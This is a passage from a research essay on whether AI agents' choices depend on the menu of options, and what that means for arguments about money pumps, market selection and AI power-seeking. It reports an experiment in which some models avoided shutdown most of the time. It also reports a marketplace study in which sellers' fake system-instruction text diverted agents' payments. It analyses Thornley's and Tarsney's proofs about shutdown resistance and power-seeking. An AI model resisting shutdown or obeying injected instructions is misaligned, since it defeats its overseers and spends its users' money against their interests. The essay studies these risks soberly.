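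Resolute choice avoids both traps. A resolute agent chooses a whole plan at the outset and carries it out, even if it would choose differently when considering a later step alone. In the two-stage sale, it plans to turn down C and then buy B, and it does so. It gets what it wanted without paying for a commitment. Its choices still depend on the menu it saw at the outset, rather than the one it currently faces.

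Most defenders of money pumps reject this. They usually object that when the resolute agent reaches the second stage, either it still prefers A to B and so acts against its own preference, or it has come to prefer B and so escaped the trap only by changing its preferences. The objection assumes that a choice should be judged only by what the agent can still reach, which the resolute agent rejects. It also concerns rationality, while the forecast is about what kinds of agents developers and customers will end up with. A firm that pays for a finished task has no obvious reason to care whether each step matches what the agent would have done if it had faced that step alone.

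A closely related argument concerns people whose attitudes to gambles don't fit expected utility theory. Critics point out that such people can end up badly off by their own standards over a series of choices. Thoma (2018) replies in *Instrumental rationality without separability* that if these attitudes matter to the person in their own right, the critics haven't shown that the person is irrational, and if they are only a means to good outcomes, the person can avoid the bad series without changing the attitudes. Something similar seems true of menus. An agent that cares whether B is the most expensive plan on offer gets something it values for its $2, while an agent that cares only about price and speed can decide in advance what to choose and stick to it.

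Thornley suggests a rule that requires even less, which is that the agent never chooses an option that is strictly worse, by its own preferences, than one it has already turned down. When the purchasing agent paid $1 for A, it turned down the chance to keep B for free. Having B after paying $2 is worse than having B for free on any menu, so the rule forbids the second payment. The agent loses $1 once instead of $2 on every round. Thornley devised the rule for agents with incomplete preferences. It is less clear-cut here, because whether having A for $1 is worse than having kept B depends on which menu the agent uses to compare them.

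The main reply to all these policies is that they require predictions or records, while an agent that ranks all the plans once and follows that ranking needs neither. Foresight and resolute choice work well only if the agent has a good idea of what offers are coming, and a purchasing agent seldom knows which supplier will call next week. Thornley's rule instead needs a record of past offers. Many AI agents start each session without one, and a firm may run hundreds of copies of the same agent, so a trader could sell the first swap to one copy and the return swap to another.

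This is a good argument for consistency where offers are frequent and hard to predict. It is weaker where a crude precaution would be enough, such as a limit on how often the agent can change plans. Forming a full ranking also takes computation, and *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* acknowledges that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute in complicated problems. It adds that a powerful machine's remaining failures might still be too subtle for people to notice.

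### From possible losses to selection

*Money-Pump Arguments* claims that preferences are irrational if there is any possible situation in which they would force an agent into a sure loss. It states that it doesn't assume anyone is likely to meet a money pump, and it doesn't aim to show that consistent preferences are useful. Most philosophers who use money pumps are likewise not making forecasts. A forecast about competition, however, depends heavily on how often such situations occur.

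Competition can change which kinds of agents exist only if agents differ in their menu effects, those differences cost users enough to affect which agents they use, and the winning agents get copied. AI agents partly meet the last condition, because every copy of a model has the same menu effects. But a developer copies the whole model, so its menu effects spread even if people chose it for its programming skill or low price. When the developer trains the next model, the effect may come back or a different one may appear. The first condition may also fail. If most buying agents run on a few models that share a weakness, customers have no consistent agent to switch to.

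Competition removes agents with small losses slowly. Suppose two kinds of agent start with equal shares of a market, and each one's share grows with the returns it earns for its users. If one kind loses 0.1% a month to menu effects, its share relative to the other's takes about 58 years to halve. If it loses 2% a month, that takes just under three years. Developers currently replace their models much sooner than either, so this kind of selection would have little time to act on any one model.

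An AI agent also normally spends someone else's money. A trader who keeps making bad trades runs out of capital, but a developer whose agent makes bad trades loses nothing unless the customer notices and leaves. Noticing is hard because a customer would need to see roughly 15,000 tasks from each of two agents to distinguish a 90% success rate from an 89% one, with 80% power at the 5% significance level.

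Bales gives further reasons to doubt that competition would make agents immune to money pumps. An agent gains nothing from being immune to exploitation that never happens. To exploit an agent with a money pump, someone must know about its weakness, want to use it, and have access to the right goods. Someone with those advantages can usually exploit the agent in other ways, which work even if its preferences are perfectly consistent. Fraudsters lie, employers use economic power, and investors profit from knowing more than the other side. The effort that goes into making an agent consistent could also have gone into teaching it about financial markets, which might protect it better.

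He also points to institutions that survive competition without being consistent. Many company boards decide by majority vote. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, then the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, even if each member's preferences are consistent. Boards still vote this way despite intense competition between companies, presumably because few people exploit the inconsistency or because the benefits of voting outweigh the harm. The example is only suggestive, since boards can control their own agendas and outside traders can't dictate their choices.

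Omohundro hoped that self-improvement would also remove inconsistencies that competitors don't punish. Bales objects that an inconsistent agent may not want a consistent successor. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A can remove the circle only by dropping one of those preferences. If the successor prefers A to C instead, it will spend resources getting A where the original agent would rather have had C. The purchasing agent has a similar problem. It will want a successor that always buys A if it redesigns itself while looking at two plans, and one that always buys B if it is looking at three.

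Bales ends with the weaker claim that pressure on AI systems will push them towards resisting exploitation, mostly in the situations they are likely to meet, and most of all where exploitation is a serious risk. This seems about right for menus too.

### What markets and animals show

Economists have long debated how far competition removes inconsistent choices by people and firms. In 1950, Armen Alchian argued that markets could make firms look as if they maximized profit even if none of them tried to, because firms that lose money disappear. But in his account, a firm only had to make a profit to survive, not the largest possible profit. A firm with some inconsistent habits can therefore survive as long as its rivals aren't much better.

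Gary Becker showed in 1962 that people who choose at random within their budgets would still, on average, buy less of a good when its price rises, because they can't afford as much of it. Market demand can therefore respond sensibly to prices even when individual buyers are inconsistent, so someone who looked only at total sales to AI agents could not tell whether the agents' choices depend on the menu.

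In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Lawrence Blume and David Easley found that in theoretical markets where traders are equally patient and can bet on or insure against everything that might happen, those with accurate beliefs drive out the rest. Attitudes to risk don't affect who survives. When some of those bets aren't available, traders with inaccurate beliefs can survive and sometimes do better than accurate ones. All the traders in these models maximize expected utility, so the results don't cover traders whose choices depend on the menu. They do show that, even in theory, a market reliably selects for accuracy only if traders can profit from each other's mistakes.

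John List's *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003) is the best-known field evidence that market experience reduces an inconsistency in people's choices. At a sports card show, List gave each person one of two collectibles of similar value, then offered to swap it for the other. Since he assigned the items at random, about half the people should have wanted to swap. Fewer than a quarter of ordinary collectors did, compared with about 45% of professional dealers. Collectors who traded often behaved more like the dealers.

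This was the endowment effect, a tendency to prefer whatever one already has, and not a decoy effect. It seems to have faded at least partly because people learned from trading, rather than because the market drove out inconsistent traders. An AI agent with fixed weights doesn't learn from its purchases in that way. Its developer would have to collect records of the bad trades and train it on them, and as with reinforcement learning, near-ties would provide very little signal.

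Animals have been under selection for much longer than AI agents, and several species still show menu effects. Melissa Bateson, Susan Healy and Andrew Hurly offered wild rufous hummingbirds artificial flowers that differed in how much nectar they held and how sugary it was. Adding a third, poorer kind of flower changed the birds' preference between the original two.

In *Irrationality in mate choice revealed by túngara frogs* (2015), Amanda Lea and Michael Ryan played female frogs recorded mating calls that differed in how attractive they were and how quickly they repeated. Adding a third, inferior call reversed the females' preference between the first two. Their preference also shifted when the third call came from a loudspeaker overhead, which they could hear but couldn't reach. So a decoy can affect a frog's choice even when the frog can't choose it, and the same may be true of a language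 model.

The single-celled slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* prefers rich food and avoids light. So in *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism* (2011), Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman made it choose between foods that differed in richness and in how brightly they were lit. Its choices between pairs of foods fitted a consistent ranking, but adding an inferior third food changed which of the other two it preferred. GPT-4o's choices between investment portfolios showed the same pattern.

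This combination may also explain why animals sometimes look more rational than people. Bales mentions research suggesting that many animals come close to satisfying the axioms of expected utility theory, which people violate in various ways. Those axioms concern pairs of options, so an animal could satisfy them and still be influenced by decoys.

These experiments show that natural selection doesn't reliably remove menu effects, but they don't show why. Nobody measured whether the effects reduced the animals' number of offspring. Decoys like the experimenters' may be rare in the wild, or the options may be so close in value that choosing the wrong one hardly matters. In some models, natural selection even favours menu effects. Unlike evolution, developers can deliberately search for a weakness and train against it.

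### Sellers who design menus for AI buyers

A seller can profit from a menu effect without a money pump. It can add a decoy to its own product page, a menu it already controls, and make extra profit on a single sale, as the cinema does with its medium popcorn. Foresight doesn't protect the agent, because there is no later trade to foresee.

Sellers also have much more to gain from near-ties than buyers have to lose. Suppose plan A is worth $10.00 to a firm after subtracting its price, and plan B is worth $9.90. The supplier makes $2 profit on A and $8 on B. Adding a decoy raises the agent's chance of choosing B from 50% to 73%, a shift of 1 nat in the log-odds. On average, the firm loses about 2 cents per purchase and the supplier gains about $1.39. The supplier therefore has a strong reason to find the decoy, while the firm has almost no reason to look for a better agent. Rival suppliers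 might compete some of this profit away by cutting the price of B or offering A more prominently, but the agent's choices would still depend on the menu.

The most detailed experiment on a market of AI buyers and sellers suggests that sellers may have easier options than using decoys. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which customers' AI agents search for a restaurant or a contractor, exchange messages with businesses' AI agents, and pay for one of the proposals they receive. A purchase satisfies a customer only if it provides everything they asked for, including features such as parking or live music. The researchers measured consumer welfare as the value of satisfied requests minus what the customers paid.

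When the search tool returned the three best matches, some agents came close to the highest possible welfare. With an ordinary text search, welfare fell as the number of results rose from 3 to 100. In the restaurant market with 100 customers and 300 businesses, the drop was 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. An ideal shopper would never do worse with a longer list, because it could ignore the extra entries.

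Other things changed along with the menu, so the decline may not be purely a menu effect, though it looks like one. Most of the agents contacted only a few businesses however many they saw, so with a longer list they could have failed to contact the best business, even if they ranked the proposals they received consistently. Bansal and colleagues suspect that talking to more unsuitable businesses also filled the agents' context with irrelevant text and made it more likely that a poor proposal arrived first.

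Across all the models, agents accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. In the least extreme case, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, the agent chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. By contrast, the order of the search results made little difference to the leading models when the businesses were identical. If the first proposal is as good as the others, the customer loses nothing by taking it. But if agents keep this habit in markets where later proposals are better, businesses will gain more by replying quickly than by improving what they sell.

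An agent that buys the first acceptable offer can't be influenced by decoys that arrive later. If customers demanded agents that wait and compare, competition could correct this habit, but the agents would then face larger menus and have more opportunities to show menu effects.

Bansal and colleagues also let businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions, including fake awards, invented reviews, warnings about food poisoning at competitors, and text disguised as system instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were much more vulnerable, and fake instructions often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business. This fits Bales's point that someone who wants to exploit an agent will use whatever works best. As long as a seller can win every sale with a line of fake instructions, it has little reason to study decoys.

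Selection could act on these differences between models, but the experiment didn't include any selection. The agents and businesses didn't learn from earlier sales, and no customer could switch to a better agent. The simulator is open source, so researchers could add both. They could give customers a choice between agents with known menu effects, let the sellers redesign their menus, and see whether the more consistent agents gained customers over many rounds.

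Customers in such a market could select against consistency. A firm that buys agents on price and task success will choose the model that completes the most tasks for the money. In Rajput and colleagues' study, scoring each label separately made Jev almost menu-independent but less accurate. A customer would notice that loss within a few hundred tasks, long before noticing a few cents lost to decoys. Unless a developer can remove the menu effect without reducing accuracy, such customers will keep choosing the model that has it.

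If decoys became a common way to cheat AI buyers, developers would probably respond before the market drove their products out. They could use a training penalty like Buchanan and Foster's, which nearly removed the effect on one kind of menu. But developers have most reason to do this for menus where someone is losing money. Ordinary sellers gain nothing by adding a decoy to a menu where one option is to switch off the firm's monitoring, so commercial pressure gives developers little reason to test or train choices there.

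## When a limited agent does better by using the menu

Some menu effects are profitable because they improve an agent's choices. An agent that can only estimate what its options are worth can often improve its estimates by comparing them, so a third option may give it a good reason to change its choice between the first two. Reinforcement learning would reward an agent for doing this, and customers would get better results. This is the strongest argument against the forecast, because more training and competition could make some menu effects larger.

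### What a decoy reveals

Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016) give a simple version of the argument in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*. Suppose an agent knows only that the values of A, B and C came independently from the same distribution. A and B are then equally likely to be the better option. Now the agent learns that B is worth more than C. Three of the six possible orders, from best to worst, fit this: B-A-C, B-C-A and A-B-C. B beats A in two of them, so the probability that B is better than A rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The agent has learned nothing about A, but it has evidence that B is good, because good options beat other options more often than poor ones do.

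The same thing happens when the agent starts with rough estimates. Suppose cloud plans are worth $50 to the firm on average, with a standard deviation of $10, and the errors in the purchasing agent's estimates have the same standard deviation. If the values and errors are both normally distributed, half the variation in the estimates is error, so the agent should move each estimate halfway back towards $50. It estimates A at $54 and B at $50, corrects these to $52 and $50, and buys A.

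Then the supplier adds plan C, which the agent also estimates at $50. C is slower than B and costs more, which the agent can see from the specifications much more easily than it can weigh A's price against B's speed. After correction, its estimates of B and C each have a remaining standard deviation of about $7.07. On average, the better of two such plans is worth about $4 (7.07/√π) more than $50. Since B is the better one, its expected worth rises to $54 and C's falls to $46. A's is still $52, so the agent should buy B.

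These choices, A from the short menu and B from the long one, are the ones that broke contraction consistency at the start. On the long menu, an agent that scored each plan separately would buy A and get $52 on average, while the agent that uses the comparison gets $54. Training that rewarded agents for the value of what they buy would favour the agent that uses the comparison.

In Howes and colleagues' full model, an agent chooses among gambles. It makes a noisy calculation of each gamble's worth, and separately compares the gambles to see which have higher probabilities and which have higher prizes. It knows the distribution the gambles come from. The errors in its calculations must be at least partly independent of the errors in its comparisons. The agent picks the gamble with the highest expected value given everything it has observed. In simulations, it earned more than an agent that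 used only the calculations, as long as the calculations were noisy.

They fitted the model to an earlier experiment in which people chose between an 83% chance of $12 and a 67% chance of $15. The decoy was either a 78% chance of $10, which is worse than the first gamble, or a 62% chance of $13, which is worse than the second. In about 20% of cases, people changed their choice with the decoy, each time picking the gamble that beat it. The fitted model's rates differed from the observed rates by about 1.2 percentage points on average. The model does less well when the decoy is better than one of the options but can't be chosen. It predicts that people will turn away from the option the decoy beats, but some experiments have found the opposite.

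### When the comparison is worth using

The argument assumes that C is a fair draw from the same source as A and B. *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* describes all the options as samples from a common environment. Howes and colleagues compare their result to the Monty Hall problem, in which a player picks one of three doors, the host opens another to show that it has no prize, and the player wins two times in three by switching. Switching wins that often only because the host always opens a losing door. If he opened one of the other two doors at random and it happened to have no prize, switching would win half the time.

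How C got onto the menu matters in the same way. If the supplier chose to promote B and then designed C to be worse, B was certain to win the comparison, so winning is no evidence that B is good. The agent should go back to valuing B at $50 and buy A. The people who switched gambles in the experiment gained nothing either, because the experimenters had planted the decoys and the two main gambles were worth about the same. An agent might still switch in such cases if it learned to use comparisons where they were informative. Houston, McNamara and Steer make this point about animals in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*. An animal's rules of behaviour may work well where they evolved but badly in a laboratory.

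The agent must also be unable to see how much better B is than C. If it knew that C was worth exactly $1 less than B, B's expected worth would rise by only 50 cents, to $50.50, and the agent should still buy A. The typical decoy is only slightly worse than its neighbour, so an agent that can measure the gap has much less reason to respond to the decoy.

### Similar options are easier to compare

Natenzon (2019), in *Random Choice and Learning*, develops a related model in which the agent's preferences never change but some pairs of options are easier to compare than others. Each option i has a fixed utility μ(i). The agent starts with the same normal prior for every option, receives a noisy signal of each one's utility, and picks the option with the highest expected utility. The errors in the signals are more strongly correlated for similar options, so they partly cancel out when the agent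 compares them. On a menu of two options, the probability of choosing i over j is

P(i over j) = Φ(√p × (μ(i) − μ(j)) / √(2(1 − σ)))

where p is the precision of the signals, σ is the correlation between the two errors, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If the utilities differ by 0.5 and p is 1, the agent picks the better option 64% of the time when σ is 0 and 87% of the time when σ is 0.9.

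When a poor option C that resembles A is added, the agent therefore quickly learns that A beats C, and this raises its estimate of A relative to B. In *Preference reversal or limited sampling?* (2016), Natenzon used the model to reanalyse the experiment on túngara frogs. Females that heard only calls A and B chose B 63% of the time. With C added, they chose A 55% of the time and B 28%. A fitted model in which B always has the highest utility gives 57% for A and 26% for B. The best mixture of fixed rankings gives 48% and 35%.

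The model has at least as many adjustable numbers as the data have independent frequencies, so the close fit is weak evidence. In a harder test, Natenzon fitted the model without the data from the menu on which the frogs could hear C but not reach it. The fitted model predicted the split between A and B on that menu to the nearest percentage point, while the mixture of rankings predicted the wrong favourite.

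### Options that signal what comes next

Some menu effects would remain useful even with better estimates. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, model an animal that gets as much food as possible per unit of time. They show that its choices can violate both independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) and transitivity, even though it makes no mistakes about what its options are worth. The model needs only two assumptions: that the options available now are evidence of what will be available soon, and that some options take longer to handle than others.

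The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* gives the example of a developer who buys, renovates and sells one house at a time. To put numbers on it, suppose house A would earn $30,000 for three months' work and house B would earn $54,000 for nine months' work. In a slow market, the developer could earn $2,000 a month from other houses. After subtracting $2,000 for each month of work, A is worth $24,000 and B is worth $36,000, so the developer buys B.

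Now house C comes up for sale. It would earn the developer $20,000 for three months' work, which is worse than A, but it's a sign that more houses are coming onto the market, so the developer's time is now worth $5,000 a month. After subtracting the value of that time, A is worth $15,000, B $9,000 and C $5,000, so the developer buys A. C will have this effect however accurately the developer values each house, unless the developer can learn about the market in some other way.

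Trimmer (2013), in *Optimal behaviour can violate the principle of regularity*, found that an animal's best policy can even violate regularity, meaning that adding an option makes the animal more likely to choose an existing one. An animal can therefore fail economists' tests of rationality while doing as well as possible biologically. *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours* (2017) examines this contrast across several species.

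### Limited attention and the cost of computing

An agent may also overlook some of its options. In *Associative Networks in Decision Making*, Li, Tang and Zhang (2026) assume that the agent has one fixed ranking and notices each option independently, with a probability that doesn't depend on the menu. Noticing one option can remind it of another. The agent then picks the best available option it has in mind, or nothing if it has none in mind.

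For example, suppose the purchasing agent ranks B above A but notices A 80% of the time and B only 40%. When the menu is {A, B}, it buys B 40% of the time, A 48% and nothing 12%. Now suppose the menu also includes plan C, which the agent ranks last but notices 70% of the time, and noticing C always reminds it of B. The agent then thinks of B, and so buys it, 82% of the time, and it buys A about 14% of the time. C has the same effect if it is sold out, because the agent only has to see it.

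Basu Mallik and colleagues model an agent that considers only some attributes, rather than only some options. Besides the averaging rule that produces the decoy effect, they study a rule that credits an option only for the attributes on which it ranks first. An agent following that rule can't violate regularity unless adding an option also changes which attributes the agent considers. So knowing that an agent has limited attention isn't enough to predict which menu effects it will show.

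These attention models describe how an agent might choose, but don't show that choosing this way is best. Whether it is best depends on the cost of closer attention. In the earlier example with three cloud plans, working out the exact worth of A and B would raise the average value of the purchase by about $2.70. If the calculation costs more than that, the agent does best to keep its rough estimates and use the comparison with C. If the cost falls below that, the agent should do the calculation and ignore C.

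### What greater capability changes

An agent can improve by making better use of noisy estimates, which can increase menu effects, or by making its estimates less noisy, which reduces menu effects. The table shows the second kind of improvement in the cloud-plan example. As before, the agent gives B and C the same estimate, then sees that B is better.

| Standard deviation of the agent's errors | Rise in B's expected worth | Largest lead in A's original estimate that C can overturn |
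|---|---|---|
| $20 | $5.05 | $25.23 |
| $10 | $3.99 | $7.98 |
| $5 | $2.52 | $3.15 |
| $1 | $0.56 | $0.57 |

Howes and colleagues likewise found no reversals when the calculations had no errors. This supports the forecast's claim about capability, but only for a fixed problem, and even then the effects may not shrink steadily as agents improve. In their model, better comparisons of attributes produce more reversals. They use this to explain why people showed larger decoy effects when they had up to eight seconds to look at the options instead of two. An agent that learned to spot dominated plans before it learned to weigh price against speed could also show larger menu effects for a while.

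More capable agents will probably also get harder problems. Suppose the agent's errors fall from $10 to $5, but the firm now uses it only for closely matched plans, whose worth has a standard deviation of $5 instead of $10. Every figure in the example halves, so the agent reverses its choices exactly as often as before. Each reversal still gains the firm money, but only half as much, so training encourages it less.

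Larger menus can have a similar effect. If an agent divides a fixed amount of computing equally among its options, and its errors average out like those of repeated measurements, going from two plans to eight doubles the standard deviation of its errors. The number of pairs it could compare also rises from 1 to 28. Jev's odds shifted more on longer lists, but padding the list with unrelated labels also made Jev less accurate, so at least some of that shift was a mistake rather than good use of the menu. Jev also lost accuracy when it scored each label separately, which is better evidence that models can benefit from seeing the other options.

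A tester would have to vary capability and difficulty separately to find out which tendency is stronger, but difficulty is hard to measure. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues, 2026) proves that three common measures are in general unrelated: the value an agent can expect from a choice, how randomly it chooses, and how confident it is of being right. So a task may not be equally hard for two models that choose equally randomly. Buchanan and Foster gave all their models the same kind of portfolio problem, so their results don't show what happens when more capable models are given harder tasks.

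### Menu-dependent estimates and menu-dependent preferences

Defenders of the forecast can reply that none of these agents changes what it wants. The purchasing agent wants the plan that is worth most to the firm, whatever the menu, and C only changes its estimate of which plan that is. *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives*, a forum post about the foraging model, likewise argues that the animal is responding to information in the presence or absence of options. The purchasing agent's switch is also consistent with Thornley's axiom, Option Set Independence, because the axiom applies to lotteries. "Buy B" offers better probabilities after the agent compares B with C than it did before, so the agent can switch without changing how it ranks any two lotteries.

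A tester can check this reply by telling the agent exactly what A and B are worth and making sure it believes the figures. A menu effect that comes from uncertainty about their worth should then disappear, while one that comes from preferences should remain. For the house developer, the tester would also have to specify what a month is worth.

Menu-dependent estimates are harder to distinguish from menu-dependent preferences when nothing outside the agent determines the right answer. Buchanan and Foster told their models each portfolio's exact return and risk, so the models had nothing to estimate except how much they valued return against risk. Howes and colleagues count errors in calculating one's own utility as noise, so on their view even that valuation could be a menu-dependent estimate. But this assumes the model has a fixed utility to estimate, which is part of what the forecast is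 meant to establish. Natenzon's approach offers a partial test. If fixed utilities fitted to choices from some menus also predict choices from others, that is some evidence of stable preferences.

The argument from noisy estimates doesn't explain Buchanan and Foster's results very well. Their added portfolio was worse than both A and B, so it gave the models no clear reason to favour either one.

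The weakest version of the forecast, that *harmful* menu effects will vanish, is consistent with these models because the menu effects in them help the agent. The stronger version, that *all measurable* menu effects will vanish, is false of agents' choices as long as agents have to estimate what their options are worth. It could still be true in tests where the agent has the same information about its options on every menu, or is told exactly what they are worth.

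The reply supports the strongest version only if that version is a claim about preferences. Even if an agent ranks outcomes the same way on menus it never saw in training, it may still make inferences in ways that no longer work. For example, if one option is to switch off the firm's monitoring, the other options could change the agent's estimate of what switching it off would achieve, and so change its choice.

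## What menu dependence changes in arguments that AI will seek power

Arguments that AI agents will seek power usually start from the idea that power gives an agent more options, and that more options never make it worse off. But if an agent's choices depend on the menu, extra options may lead it to pick something that it would earlier have judged worse than its original choice. Proofs that assume menu-independence don't cover such an agent. Other proofs don't need that assumption, though, and some menu effects make an agent more likely to seek power.

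### Where Tarsney's proof needs a fixed ranking

Tarsney measures how much power a position gives an agent by the lotteries over final outcomes that the agent could bring about from there. One position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other offers and at least one more. Since nobody knows what future agents will want, Tarsney draws the agent's utility function at random. The distribution must treat all outcomes alike, give some probability to every region of possible utilities, and give none to agents that value every outcome equally. Proposition 1 states that if one of two positions gives more power in this sense, an expected-utility maximizer with such a random utility function is more likely than not to choose it.

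For example, suppose one position lets the purchasing agent choose between cloud plans A and B, and another lets it choose among A, B and C. If we ignore exact ties in utility, C is the agent's favourite one time in three, and in those cases it takes the larger menu. Otherwise it values the two menus equally and picks one at random, as Tarsney assumes. Overall, it takes the larger menu two times in three.

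In the general proof, the larger position is never worse than the smaller one, because it includes the smaller one's best lottery. If it also includes a lottery that the smaller one lacks, some utility function ranks that lottery above everything in the smaller position, because a plane can separate any point from a closed convex set that doesn't contain it. Every utility function close enough to that one does too, so the larger position is strictly better with positive probability. The agent takes the larger position whenever it is better and half the time when the two are tied, so it takes the larger position more than half the time overall.

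The argument needs a fixed ranking to show that the larger position is never worse. Keeping the old best lottery available helps only if the agent would still choose it, or something it ranks at least as high, once the extra lotteries are added. Tarsney ensures this by valuing each position at the highest expected utility available from it, and by assuming that agents are certain they will go on maximizing the same utility function. Proposition 2 uses the same valuation for positions that extend the agent's reach in every direction, as extra money or computing power might. According to Proposition 2, the agent will almost certainly take such a position and will accept some risk to get it.

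### An agent that turns options down

Suppose the purchasing agent strictly prefers A to B when only those two are on offer, but strictly prefers B once C is also available. The firm offers it access to a second supplier that sells only C. The agent foresees that it will buy B if it accepts and A if it declines, so it is in effect choosing between A and B. It prefers A in that choice, so it declines, and it would pay a small fee to keep C off its menu. No agent with a fixed ranking would pay that fee, because it could always ignore C.

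This result depends on how the agent judges the offer. The agent could instead treat C as already available, since it only has to accept. It would then prefer B to A, as it does when C is available. Because it expects to buy B only if it has access to C, it would accept the offer and even pay for the access. An agent without foresight wouldn't care about the offer, because it would expect to buy A either way. A resolute agent wouldn't care either, because it could plan to buy B and carry out the plan with or without access. The same menu effect can make an agent refuse options, pay for them or ignore them.

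Menu effects that come from learning make larger menus more attractive. In the earlier example with noisy estimates, comparing B with C raised the expected worth of the agent's purchase from $52 to $54, so the agent would pay up to $2 for access to C. Tarsney similarly argues that free information in general never shrinks the set of lotteries an agent can bring about, because the agent can always act as if it hadn't received the information. If training preserves menu effects mainly where they improve an agent's choices, the remaining effects will tend to make the agent want more options.

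### What Thornley's theorem needs

Thornley considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. Call these actions Leave, Prevent and Cause. They affect only the probability that someone presses the button, which might be 10% after Prevent, 50% after Leave and 90% after Cause. Thornley's First Theorem has six conditions:

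- *Option Set Independence.* The agent's preference between two lotteries is the same in every option set.
- *Backward Induction.* The agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step after each action, and uses these predictions to work out which lottery each action gives it.
- *Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.* The agent doesn't care which of the three actions it took, except for what follows.
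- *Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries.* If the agent is indifferent between two lotteries, moving probability from one to the other inside a larger lottery makes no difference to it.
- *Transitivity.* If the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z.
- *Better Chances.* The agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one.

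Such an agent reliably chooses Prevent if it prefers what would happen with the button unpressed to what would happen with it pressed, and Cause if it has the opposite preference.

The proof uses the two indifference conditions to show that the agent cares only about whether someone presses the button, not about how it acted beforehand. If the agent prefers to stay on, Better Chances implies that it prefers a 90% chance of staying on to a 50% or 10% chance. Backward Induction links those chances to the three actions, so the agent prefers Prevent to both alternatives. By Thornley's assumption about strict preferences, it therefore chooses Prevent.

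Option Set Independence lets the proof combine comparisons between lotteries that never appear on the same menu. The agent chooses among three gambles between staying on and shutting down, so staying on for certain and shutting down for certain may not be options. One step also compares Leave with an imaginary gamble in which the agent chooses Leave but gets the odds that Prevent would give. Without the axiom, a preference for staying on might not carry over to the menu the agent faces.

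Dropping this condition alone is therefore enough to block the theorem. Imagine an agent that prefers staying on to shutting down when those are its only options, but is indifferent between them whenever it can interfere with the button. It can satisfy the other five conditions, and it has no reason to choose Prevent. (It has no reason to avoid Prevent either.)

But most menu effects wouldn't help in this way. If the other five conditions hold for the preferences the agent has on each menu, the proof needs only the menu of Prevent, Leave and Cause. An agent that prefers staying on when it faces that menu will choose Prevent, however its preferences change on other menus. The theorem fails to apply only if the agent loses its preference about shutdown on that particular menu, so it still covers an agent that merely switches cloud plans when it sees a decoy.

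Thornley's other two theorems also assume Option Set Independence. The Second Theorem adds Transitivity and Completeness, the second of which rules out unranked pairs. It suggests that useful agents will usually have some preference about shutdown. Thornley imagines an agent that can discover between zero and five facts before an early shutdown or a late one, and always prefers more facts when the timing is the same. The agent can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 pairs that combine an early shutdown with a late one. The Third Theorem also assumes Pareto Indifference, which makes the agent indifferent between two histories if they go equally well at every step and end in shutdown at the same time. Under these assumptions, more patient agents will give up more now to influence the button later. Thornley sees some promise in designing agents to violate Option Set Independence, but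 notes that the proposed design has other failures.

### What happens when someone asks the agent to shut down

Thorstad questions the theorem without disputing its menu condition. In Thornley's set-up, nobody has asked the agent to shut down. Thorstad adds an earlier step in which a person may ask it to. An agent that hears the request has reason to think that carrying on could be disastrous, so it may prefer to shut down. It may also care about respecting people's wishes. In that case it isn't indifferent between obeying and interfering with the button, so it violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. Thorstad compares this to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting from the street but drops it when told to.

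(Thorstad also states Better Chances in a weaker form, on which a higher chance of a preferred lottery is at least as good. That version wouldn't prove the theorem, because an agent could prefer staying on and still be indifferent between Prevent and Leave.)

An agent with menu-independent preferences could still let people switch it off when they ask, for either of two reasons. The request changes what the agent believes, or it turns "stay on" into "stay on after someone asked me to stop", which is a different option.

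Thornley anticipates part of this objection. Developers could train an agent not to interfere with its shutdown button, but the agent might learn to avoid only the methods they trained against, or find a goal that outweighs its reluctance to interfere. Thorstad replies that developers would need to train this aversion only if the agent were otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop, which Thornley hasn't shown. They therefore disagree about how much concern for people's wishes ordinary training gives agents, and neither the theorem nor the menu condition resolves that.

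Thorstad also thinks the experimental evidence is too thin to settle the question. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the prompt included an instruction to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over all others lowered its rate to 2%. The strong effect of these instructions supports Thorstad's view that requests matter. But the experiment involved no serious harm, and the models had little to gain by staying on.

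### Power-seeking without optimal choice

Even if few agents satisfy the conditions of Tarsney's and Thornley's proofs, a broader result may still apply. Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli proved in 2022 that tendencies towards power depend on whether changing an agent's goal can redirect its choices, and don't require the agent to choose the best option.

Suppose one outcome is available if the agent shuts down and two others only if it stays on. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. A maximizer stays on in four of them, because the 10 goes to one of the two staying-on outcomes. A minimizer also stays on in four of the six, because the 0 is just as likely to go to one of those outcomes.

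In its simplest form, the condition requires one way of rearranging the outcomes in the agent's goal. Whenever the original goal makes the agent more likely to pick from the smaller set, the rearranged goal must make it more likely to pick from the larger one. If such a rearrangement exists, at least as many rearrangements of any goal favour the larger set as favour the smaller. If *n* rearrangements work and never lead to the same goal twice, at least *n* times as many favour the larger set.

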